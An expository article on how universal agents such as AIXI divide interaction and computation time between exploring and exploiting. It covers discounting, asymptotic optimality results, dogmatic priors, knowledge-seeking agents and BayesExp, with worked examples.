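# How universal agents decide what to learn and when: time allocation in AIXI, its approximations and its alternatives

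## The problem and the terms it needs

A universal agent is an agent designed to do well in any environment that a computer program could generate. The best-known model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. A universal agent starts with no knowledge of its particular environment, so it has to spend part of its life learning about it. Its designer has to decide what it should learn, when, and what it should give up to do so.

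Suppose an agent has 100 actions left. It stands in a corridor where each action earns half a point of reward, and three doors lead to rooms it has never entered. A room may give a full point per action, or nothing. The agent must decide which room to enter first, how long to stay in a room that has given no reward so far, and whether to try the other doors once it has found a good room. It must also decide how long to think before it moves, because comparing the many possible plans takes work.

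### Two budgets

The choices about rooms use *interaction time*, the limited number of actions an agent can take, each of which may bring reward, information or both. The choice about thinking uses *computation time*, the limited number of processing steps the agent can spend on predicting, planning and searching. Thinking often uses up time the agent needs for acting. For example, a robot that stops in the road to plan its crossing has fewer seconds left to cross. In the standard mathematical setting, the two kinds of time are separate. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and nothing more happens until the agent acts again, so thinking longer doesn't reduce the number of actions it has left.

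An agent with unlimited computing power therefore faces only the first budget, and the theory starts with such an agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes unlimited computational resources and points out that artificial intelligence still does not become trivial. Unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial, since a machine can work through every line of play, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is hard even to state those problems exactly. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) acknowledges that AIXI and the algorithmic information theory it rests on mostly neglect computation time.

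Interaction time is scarce no matter how fast the computer is. Hutter considers an agent that exchanges something like video images with the world and lives for on the order of $2^{32}$ cycles, about four billion. Each cycle has $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and perception, so the agent can never try everything, and in most cases it will never see exactly the same thing twice. Anyone who builds an agent has to account for limits on both computation and interaction time.

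### Programs as hypotheses

A program is a finite string of bits that a computer can run. A universal computer, or universal Turing machine, can run any program, so it can imitate any other computer given enough time and memory.

In Hutter's setting, a single program can represent the agent's whole environment. It reads the agent's actions one at a time and outputs an observation and a reward after each. Such a program could encode a simple rule, such as "the left room is always empty and the right room gives a reward on every third visit", or a whole video game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) assumes, like most of the field, that a computer could simulate every physical process. If so, the programs include one for any world the agent could physically inhabit.

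The agent does not know which program it is dealing with, so it weighs the candidates using a rule from Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability in the 1960s. Under his *universal prior*, a program of length $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance that $\ell$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out exactly that program. Before seeing any evidence, the agent therefore treats a 10-bit program as 1,024 times more probable than a 20-bit one. Hutter presents the rule as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Occam's advice to prefer the simplest.

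The number of bits a hypothesis takes depends on the universal computer that runs it. Moving to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that translates between the two. Theorists often treat this as harmless, since a fixed addition stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Genewein and colleagues are less sure about this in practice, and the example supports their doubt, because a 10-bit interpreter is enough to cancel the 1,024-fold advantage.

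The agent learns from evidence by Bayesian updating. It keeps its complete *history*, the record of every action, observation and reward so far. After each new observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights. A deterministic program gives each observation a probability of either one or zero, so updating amounts to removing the programs that fail to reproduce the history.

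Noisy hypotheses lose weight gradually. Suppose a lamp hangs over one of the doors. Under a 10-bit hypothesis it shows green or red at random with equal odds, and under a 20-bit hypothesis it is always green. The shorter hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Each green light halves that ratio, because the shorter hypothesis gave green a probability of one half and the longer one gave it a probability of one. Each green light therefore offsets one bit of the difference in program length. After ten greens in a row the two hypotheses have equal weight, and after twenty the longer one has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter. A single red light at any point eliminates the longer hypothesis.

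To predict what an action will bring, the agent averages over everything it still considers possible. Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the next action and $e$ for the observation and reward that follow. If the hypothesis $\nu$ currently has weight $w_\nu$, the prediction is

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

This average $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is a *Bayesian mixture* over environments. It is called the universal mixture when the hypotheses are all the environments a program could generate and the starting weights come from the universal prior. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents usually do well only if the true environment is among the ones they consider. The universal mixture therefore leaves out as few environments as possible.

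### Horizon and discounting

To choose an action, the agent needs beliefs and a *horizon*, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. In the corridor the horizon is 100 actions, and it affects every decision about learning. Something the agent discovers on its fifth action can earn it extra reward 95 times, compared with five times if it makes the same discovery on its ninety-fifth action.

The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. But Hutter observes that $m$ is usually not known in advance, because how long people keep an agent running depends on how well it performs. *Discounting* removes the need for a fixed last step by giving less weight to rewards that are further off. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that can represent the agent's chance of surviving each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward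 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

A discounted agent has no last step, but in practice it looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and related agents, defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which the remaining discount weights add up to no more than some small amount. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99 percent of the total weight. By choosing $\gamma$, the designer has again picked a time scale, though less openly, which is Hutter's objection to geometric discounting.

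He considers two ways around it. The first discounts rewards by a power of the agent's age, so that its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. He thinks people are somewhat like this, since they rarely plan for many more years than they have already lived. The second, which he prefers, gives step $k$ the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $k$. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function.

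An agent that gives equal weight to all future rewards over an endless life can postpone reward forever. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days may then take $l$ days off, and only days off bring reward. If its life lasts 110 days, the best plan is to work for ten days and rest for the remaining hundred. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would yield only about 73 days of rest. A longer life justifies a longer stretch of work at the start. If life is endless, working one more day always earns a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and never collects any reward. This happens even if the agent knows the rules of its world perfectly.

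No choice of horizon is uniquely correct. Genewein and colleagues say the same of discounting schemes in general for tasks without a fixed end. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a central topic for any system that plans, or a minor detail provided the horizon is long enough.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI puts these pieces together. If an agent knew the true probabilities of its environment, ordinary decision theory would tell it how to act: choose whatever maximises expected reward up to the horizon. Hutter's step was to put the universal mixture in the place of the true probabilities. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the version with a fixed lifetime in one line:

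$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the current step and $m$ is the final step. The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is the universal computer, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

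The last sum considers one possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards from step 1 to step $m$. It adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The first $k-1$ steps have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts them, and this is the only learning AIXI does.

The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards the agent would receive in that life from now until the end. It leaves out past rewards because no choice can change them.

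The rest is a chain of maximums and sums. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back at one step, and each maximum picks the best action at that step. The "arg max" at the front returns the action itself, which the agent carries out. When the next observation arrives, the agent repeats the whole calculation from there.

The maximums and sums alternate in the order in which things happen, and a version of the corridor with only one door shows why they have to. Suppose two programs of equal length are consistent with the history. Under one, the room pays a point per action, and under the other it pays nothing. The agent can tell which is true as soon as it is inside. Walking through the door takes one action in either direction and earns nothing. If the agent had to fix all 100 actions in advance, it would do best to stay in the corridor for 50 points, since entering and remaining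 in the room has an expected value of 49.5. But because later actions can depend on earlier observations, the agent can go in, stay if the room pays and walk back if it does not. This plan earns 99 points if the room pays and 49 if it does not, or 74 on average. With only three actions left, staying in the corridor is better, because it earns 1.5 points while going in to check averages 1.25.

A designer has to supply the sets of possible actions and perceptions, the universal computer and the lifetime. The formula then fixes what AIXI does at every step, up to ties. It sets aside no time for exploring, so AIXI explores only when the calculation favours it, which may or may not be often enough. The formula also doesn't account for the computation needed to evaluate it. Even with two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, 100 steps allow $4^{100}$ different sequences of actions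 and responses, roughly $10^{60}$. The last sum in the formula ranges over infinitely many programs, and no computer can evaluate AIXI exactly. Any agent built on this model must therefore also ration its computation.

### A name for the problem, and four questions

"The time-allocation problem" is a convenient name for all this, but it isn't a standard term in the AIXI literature. Writers on AIXI mostly discuss it as the dilemma between exploration and exploitation, which Aslanides introduces by asking how an agent can know that it is making "the best use of your time". The words "time allocation" come from research on algorithm portfolios, which are collections of problem-solving programs that share a machine, and from research on the "strategic student", a learner who must divide limited study time among several subjects. In the portfolio research, *Algorithm Selection as a Bandit Problem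 with Unbounded Losses* (Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, 2008) uses "time allocator" for a function that turns the programs' past performance into shares of running time.

These literatures rarely share notation or even a goal. Four questions make their proposals comparable.

- **What is divided?** It may be the agent's actions, its processing steps or both, and the things competing for them may be rooms to visit, programs to test or facts to learn.
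- **By what rule?** The shares may follow from the length of a program, from expected reward, from recent progress or from an explicit estimate of what more thinking would be worth.
- **With what guarantee?** Some rules come with a theorem, which may hold only in the very long run or only for certain environments. Others have experiments behind them and no theorem.
- **At what cost?** A rule can use up the very time it was meant to divide. An agent that needs a million processing steps to decide how to spend the next thousand has gained nothing from deciding well.

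## How AIXI decides what to learn

The AIXI formula has no term for curiosity, so a plan doesn't score higher just because the agent would learn from it. AIXI explores only when it expects more reward from doing so, as in the one-door corridor.

AIXI divides its interaction time by weighing the extra reward it expects from a piece of knowledge before the horizon against the reward it gives up to get that knowledge. It spends no time on facts that have no bearing on reward, but it may still learn them by accident, because Bayesian updating uses every observation, including those the agent did not seek.

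### An example with sixteen functions

Hutter illustrates the rule with function minimisation, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an input to an unknown function, sees the function's value there, and tries to get low values. In his example, the inputs are 0 and 1, and each has a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent considers the 16 possible functions equally likely, so its first choice has an expected value of 2.5 whichever input it picks. Suppose it picks 0 and sees a 2.

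A *greedy* agent looks only at the next guess. Input 0 will certainly give 2 and input 1 has an expected value of 2.5, so the agent guesses 0 again. It learns nothing new, so it faces the same comparison on the next turn and guesses 0 forever. Input 1 had a one-in-four chance of giving 1 every time.

Acting greedily does no harm when the task is only to predict a sequence, because the agent sees the next bit and learns the same amount from it whatever it predicted. In function minimisation, however, the agent sees the function's values only at the points it chooses to evaluate, so its choices affect what it learns.

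Hutter's solution is to minimise the sum of all the values up to the horizon, alternating minimums and averages in the order of events, as in the AIXI formula. It is easy to work out when this makes the agent try input 1. With $m$ guesses left, staying with input 0 costs $2m$. One trial of input 1 costs 2.5 on average, and afterwards the agent can use whichever input is better. The better value is 1 with probability one quarter and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.75. The trial therefore pays when

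$$2.5 + 1.75\,(m-1) < 2m,$$

that is, when $m$ is greater than 3.

| Guesses left | Cost of staying with input 0 | Expected cost with one trial of input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.25 |
| 100 | 200 | 175.75 |

If the trial is worth making, the agent should make it immediately, since each guess it waits leaves one fewer that can benefit. Whether the trial is worth making also depends on what the agent has seen. If input 0 had given a 1, the lowest possible value, no horizon would justify a trial. If it had given a 3 or a 4, even the greedy agent would have switched.

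### What Hutter expected

The universal version of this agent replaces the 16 equally likely functions with every function a program can compute, weighted by simplicity. Hutter states that this agent never stops searching. It will test every input if there are finitely many, and infinitely many inputs if there are not, provided the horizon is long enough. He cites his original 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and a later book for the proof.

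He had no rigorous results on how good the guesses would be, but he expected the agent to solve the problem of exploration and exploitation "in a universally optimal way" because its beliefs converge rapidly to the truth. He made the same claim for AIXI as a whole, meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction.

That expectation assumes that a long enough horizon keeps the agent exploring, that beliefs that converge to the truth lead to the right actions, and that the choice of universal computer, which fixes the prior, makes little difference. Later work examined these assumptions one at a time, and Hutter co-wrote two of the papers that found problems with them.

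### Why AIXI can stop exploring

To check the first assumption, one needs an exact standard for learning well in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two. Write $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$ for the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $\mu$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$ for the best that any policy could earn from the same position. Let $h_t$ be the history the agent has actually produced by step $t$. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

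$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Such an agent can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to zero.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and published a journal paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). The result covers any Bayesian agent with a static prior, which its designer fixes at the start and only evidence changes afterwards. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, at least in some environments and after some histories. They found this surprising because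 people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

For example, suppose there is a lever in the corridor. Staying in the corridor earns half a point per action. Pulling the lever earns nothing while it is inactive, but once it becomes active, every pull earns a full point, forever. The agent assigns some positive weight to the possibility that the lever never becomes active, and to each possible step at which it might.

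With a discount factor of 0.99, all future steps together count for as much as 100 undiscounted ones, so staying is worth 50 points. If the lever is live with probability $p$, pulling it once and then acting optimally is worth $100p + 49.5(1-p)$. Pulling is therefore better than staying only if $p$ is above roughly 1 percent.

Each failed pull rules out every hypothesis under which the lever has already gone live, leaving only later dates. The weights sum to at most one, so the total weight on dates after step $t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. After some failed pull, the agent gives the lever less than a 1 percent chance of ever going live and never pulls it again. If the lever goes live after that, the agent earns half a point per action forever while a full point is available, so neither the gap nor its average over time shrinks.

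A more patient agent keeps trying for longer. A discount factor of 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 0.1 percent, but no factor below one lowers it to zero. This does not contradict Hutter's claim about function minimisation, because the function there stays the same. One test of each input settles its value for good, and a long enough horizon makes it worth testing them all. A dead lever, by contrast, may later become live, so there is always something left to test.

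### Which discount functions allow an agent to keep learning

Lattimore and Hutter then found that whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better depends on the discount function. For simplicity, they considered only deterministic environments, where the same actions always bring the same results.

"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount function. The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. From some step $T$ onwards, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in this environment never plays down for an unbroken stretch that covers a quarter of its remaining discount weight, because each such stretch would pull its value clearly below 1/2.

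The second environment is the same as the first until $T$. After that, once the agent has played one such stretch of downs, every further down earns a full point. The agent never plays the stretch, so it cannot tell the two environments apart, and its value in the second stays at a half or less. Always playing down would be worth at least three quarters. An agent that meets the strong standard in the first environment therefore fails it in the second.

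This proof assumes that a policy is a fixed function from histories to actions, so it doesn't cover agents that choose partly at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes such an agent that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, provided its horizon is bounded. The paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon can do so.

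The weak standard is attainable under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a policy that usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history. At step $n$ it starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/n$, and the burst lasts about $\log n$ steps. On average, the agent explores for fewer than 200 of the first million steps. Because the effective horizon has a constant length under geometric discounting, every burst after some point is long enough to contain any plan that matters to the agent. The bursts never stop, so the agent will eventually try the right plan by chance.

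This fails if the horizon grows too fast. With a discount weight of $1/(k(k+1))$ on step $k$, half of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. A reward could then require the agent to explore without a break for as long as it has already lived, and still be worth pursuing. An agent that keeps exploring this way spends a fixed share of its life on it, so its average shortfall from the optimal value does not go to zero. If it stops, it can miss the reward. Lattimore and Hutter show that no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under this discount.

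More generally, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives the necessary condition that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Both schemes Hutter proposed in place of geometric discounting violate this condition, since their horizons grow at least in proportion to age. Looking further ahead makes exploration more worthwhile, but the agent must also learn more before it can be sure of acting well.

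No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because for each such policy some environment contains a copy of it and gives a point for every action except the one the policy picks. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment is about as complex as the agent, and that the real world is not usually adversarial in this way.

### What AIXI's beliefs converge to

Hutter's second assumption was that accurate beliefs would produce good behaviour, though his 2003 chapter warned that this does not follow. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows why. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, with only a small total number of errors, but it generally does not learn the value of actions it does not take. The agent that has given up on the lever predicts the corridor perfectly, and nothing it sees there will correct its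 mistake about the lever.

The two do go together in some kinds of environment, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state. If the effective horizon also grows without bound, a Bayesian agent that considers only environments of this kind is strongly asymptotically optimal. No mistake is permanent there, and the growing horizon eventually makes every remaining doubt worth resolving. The lever's environment is not in this class because its rules change over time.

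### Dogmatic priors

The third assumption, that the choice of universal computer hardly matters, holds for sequence prediction but not for AIXI. In sequence prediction, a different computer changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. But for any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

The construction takes an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. It defines a special environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent does what $\pi$ would do. From the first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays zero reward for ever. The new prior mixes the two:

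$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it *dogmatic*.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\pi$ is "stay in the corridor", which earns half a point per action. The agent starts out about 99 percent sure that it lives in $\nu$. As long as it stays in the corridor, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change its confidence. If it opens a door, it expects zero reward forever with 99 percent probability and at most full reward otherwise, so opening the door is worth less than 0.01, while staying is worth 0.5. The agent therefore stays for as long as the expected value of staying is above 0.01.

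A small change of computer is enough to produce this. A program written for the ordinary computer needs at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits on the dogmatic one, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. So the prior is far from ruling out normal worlds, but it gives more weight to one unpleasant world. Evidence can correct a bad prior only if the agent collects it, and AIXI never makes the observation that would refute the unpleasant world.

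With such a prior, AIXI can stay forever with any option that gives some reward. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, it may stay with a machine that almost never pays. In a prediction task that gives one point per correct bit, it may follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent with a horizon of one step is an exception and does succeed at sequence prediction, because the threat of losing all later reward doesn't affect its choices.

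Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. The universal computer scrambles the agent's actions with a random string of $m$ bits before the environment receives them. Every action then has the same expected value, so AIXI has no reason to prefer exploring, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This computer is contrived, because its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, so the designer has to know the agent's lifetime and design the machine around it.

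### Bayes-optimal and asymptotically optimal

A defender of AIXI can accept all of these theorems and deny that they reveal a mistake. AIXI is *Bayes-optimal*, which means that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior. This is true by definition, and Hutter suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal "by construction", much as statisticians regard the standard Bayesian solution to bandit problems. Asymptotic optimality is a different goal, which requires good results in every possible environment, including those the agent considers very improbable, and ignores how much reward the agent loses along the way. The agent that gave up on the lever did so because it expected another pull to lose more reward than it gained. Given its beliefs, that was the right decision, even if the lever later started working.

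*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example where never exploring is clearly sensible. An agent faces 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing, but the agent does not know which machine pays 1. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that stays with the first machine loses one point compared with an agent that knows the best machine. An agent that searches for the best machine tries about half of the others before finding it, and loses around 500 points. Under geometric discounting, staying is Bayes-optimal whenever the first machine's shortfall is less than $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.0099 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent that stays never finds out which machine is best, so it fails by the asymptotic standard.

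The asymptotic standard also works poorly in environments with *traps*, which are situations the agent cannot leave. In Hutter's example, the first action leads permanently to either heaven, with full reward, or hell, with none, and the agent cannot know which action leads where. Each choice leads to hell in one of the two possible environments, so no agent can do well in both. Yet every agent is asymptotically optimal here, even one in hell, because nothing it does after the first step affects its reward. The 2019 paper on strong optimality acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets zero reward thereafter also meets the standard.

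Asymptotic optimality is a dangerous standard to meet for an agent that can still act. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that asymptotically optimal agents have to "try everything" infinitely often, so every conceivable event either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Such an agent therefore ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. Leike and Hutter have similar doubts about the weak standard, because it requires exploratory actions that the agent itself expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. They leave open what a good standard would be.

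Some researchers now want an agent that avoids exploring. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a variant of AIXI that considers rewards as low as a large negative number $-L$ possible, although its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a possible large loss, so it keeps to what it knows, somewhat like an agent with a dogmatic prior. Trusted mentors explore instead. They take over at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ (about once in 100 steps by the millionth step), and also whenever the agent's expected reward falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, but it can miss good strategies that neither it nor a mentor has tried.

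So not exploring can be right, given the prior. This is a weak defence of AIXI, because the prior can justify nearly anything. Leike and Hutter prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only Bayes-optimal one under some universal prior. An older result shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not strengthen the defence either. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, since for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish other policies.

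Deciding how much time AIXI should spend on learning then requires deciding which universal prior is reasonable. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, also asked what more specific prior could replace a merely universal one. One could rule out priors based on contrived computers, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation never settles on a stable ranking. Requiring a computer to be easy to simulate on some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

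## Universal agents with an added rule for exploring

Without a satisfactory prior, one option is to stop relying on the prior to decide when the agent explores. AIXI stops pulling the lever because it expects too little reward from another pull. Several later agents have the same kind of beliefs as AIXI and update them in the same way, but an added rule sometimes makes them explore even when they expect this to reduce their reward. The rules differ in when the agent explores, for how long, and what it looks for.

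### Agents that seek only knowledge

The most drastic change is to drop reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He argued that AIXI is not fully autonomous, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher. Such an agent explores at every step, so it only has to decide what to explore.

For that it needs a measure of how much an action would teach it. An *entropy-seeking* agent uses unpredictability. With $\xi$ as the agent's mixture of hypotheses, $h$ as the history and $e$ as the next observation, the entropy of an action $a$ is

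$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h, a)\, \log_2 \xi(e \mid h, a).$$

An outcome the agent is sure of has zero entropy, and the flip of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

An *information-seeking* agent instead maximises *information gain*, the expected change in its beliefs about its environment, measured in bits:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)\, \log_2 \frac{\nu(e \mid h, a)}{\xi(e \mid h, a)}.$$

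The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction of one hypothesis $\nu$ is from the mixture's. The outer sum averages this over the hypotheses by their current weights $w_\nu$. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction, the fraction is always one, its logarithm is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the action. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives both formulas for whole plans up to a finite horizon, so that an agent can take several uninformative steps to reach an informative observation.

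To see the difference, suppose the corridor contains a coin-flipping machine and one closed door. The coin is fair under every hypothesis. The room behind the door contains a reward under hypotheses with a total weight of one quarter, and one look inside reveals whether it does.

| Action | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Open the door for the first time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
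| Open the door again | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent flips the coin forever and never opens the door. Planning further ahead does not help it, because ten flips are worth 10 bits, while nine flips and a look behind the door are worth 9.81. The information-seeking agent opens the door at once and ignores the machine.

The agent would not ignore a coin it was unsure about. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the first flip has an information gain of 0.31 bits, and the agent might well keep flipping for a while. But it can learn at most one bit from all the flips together, because the only thing to learn is which of the two coins it has.

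Information gain equals the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the outcome under the individual hypotheses. The subtracted term is noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. A deterministic world has no noise, so the two agents behave alike. Leike and Hutter report that both are strongly asymptotically optimal in such worlds, with value counted in knowledge instead of reward.

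*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that in noisy worlds, the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. AIXI generally doesn't learn these, which is why it can stay wrong about the lever. The paper also shows that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, which makes sense because it could learn nothing more in a trap where nothing new can happen.

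In a universal mixture, the probabilities of all possible observations can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. This can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In an example by Leike and Hutter, one action brings an observation with a probability of only 0.1, but that observation would reveal which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. Another action brings the same observation under both hypotheses, with a probability of 0.5. The entropy formula gives the first action 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent chooses the second, from which it learns nothing. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the values become 1 bit and 0 bits.

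*QKSA* (Sarkar, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2021) extends the information-seeking agent to quantum environments. It replaces the divergence between probability distributions with measures of distance between density matrices, which describe quantum states.

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to stay where it finds a lot of reward. To be useful for ordinary tasks, it needs a rule for when to stop learning and start collecting reward.

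### BayesExp explores when there is enough left to learn

Lattimore and Hutter's agent BayesExp switches between AIXI and an information-seeking agent. The designer fixes in advance a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero as the step $t$ increases. The agent calculates how much information the best exploring plan could gain within its effective horizon, beyond which only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight remains. If that is more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step and then checks again.

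This agent returns to the lever. Suppose the lever goes live some time after the last pull, and the hypothesis that has the right date has a weight of one in a billion. AIXI ignores a chance this small. But nothing that happens in the corridor reduces the weight, so a pull keeps offering at least $3 \times 10^{-8}$ bits of information. The threshold eventually drops below that, after at most about $10^{15}$ steps if $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$.

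BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable stochastic environment, as long as the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition. The proof shows that the agent knows enough when it is not exploring, and that it does not explore too much.

The first part follows from the threshold, because when the agent acts like AIXI, no plan within its horizon could give it more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits of information. The hypotheses that still have substantial weight must therefore nearly agree about the results of every plan, including plans the agent doesn't intend to follow. If they disagreed about a plan's results, trying it would be informative.

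The second part is a matter of counting. Suppose the prior contains $B$ bits of uncertainty, with $B$ finite. Each exploration phase up to step $t$ is expected to gain more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits, so there can be at most $B/\varepsilon_t$ such phases on average. Each lasts at most one effective horizon $H_t$ (under geometric discounting, earlier phases are shorter). The expected share of its life that the agent has spent exploring is then at most

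$$\frac{B \, H_t}{t\,\varepsilon_t}.$$

The threshold must fall slowly enough for this to go to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the bound takes the following values.

| Step $t$ | Threshold in bits | Length of a phase | Largest expected share of life spent exploring, per bit of initial uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{6}$ | 0.001 | 688 steps | 69% |
| $10^{8}$ | 0.0001 | 917 steps | 9.2% |
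| $10^{10}$ | 0.00001 | 1,146 steps | 1.1% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.000001 | 1,375 steps | 0.14% |

These are upper bounds, and an agent in an easy world may explore far less. But for an agent with ten bits of uncertainty, the bound doesn't restrict exploration at all until about 80 million steps have passed. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy and gives a finite-time bound on the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than it could. This bound is close to the best possible for the hardest environments in a very general class, and the algorithm adapts to easier ones.

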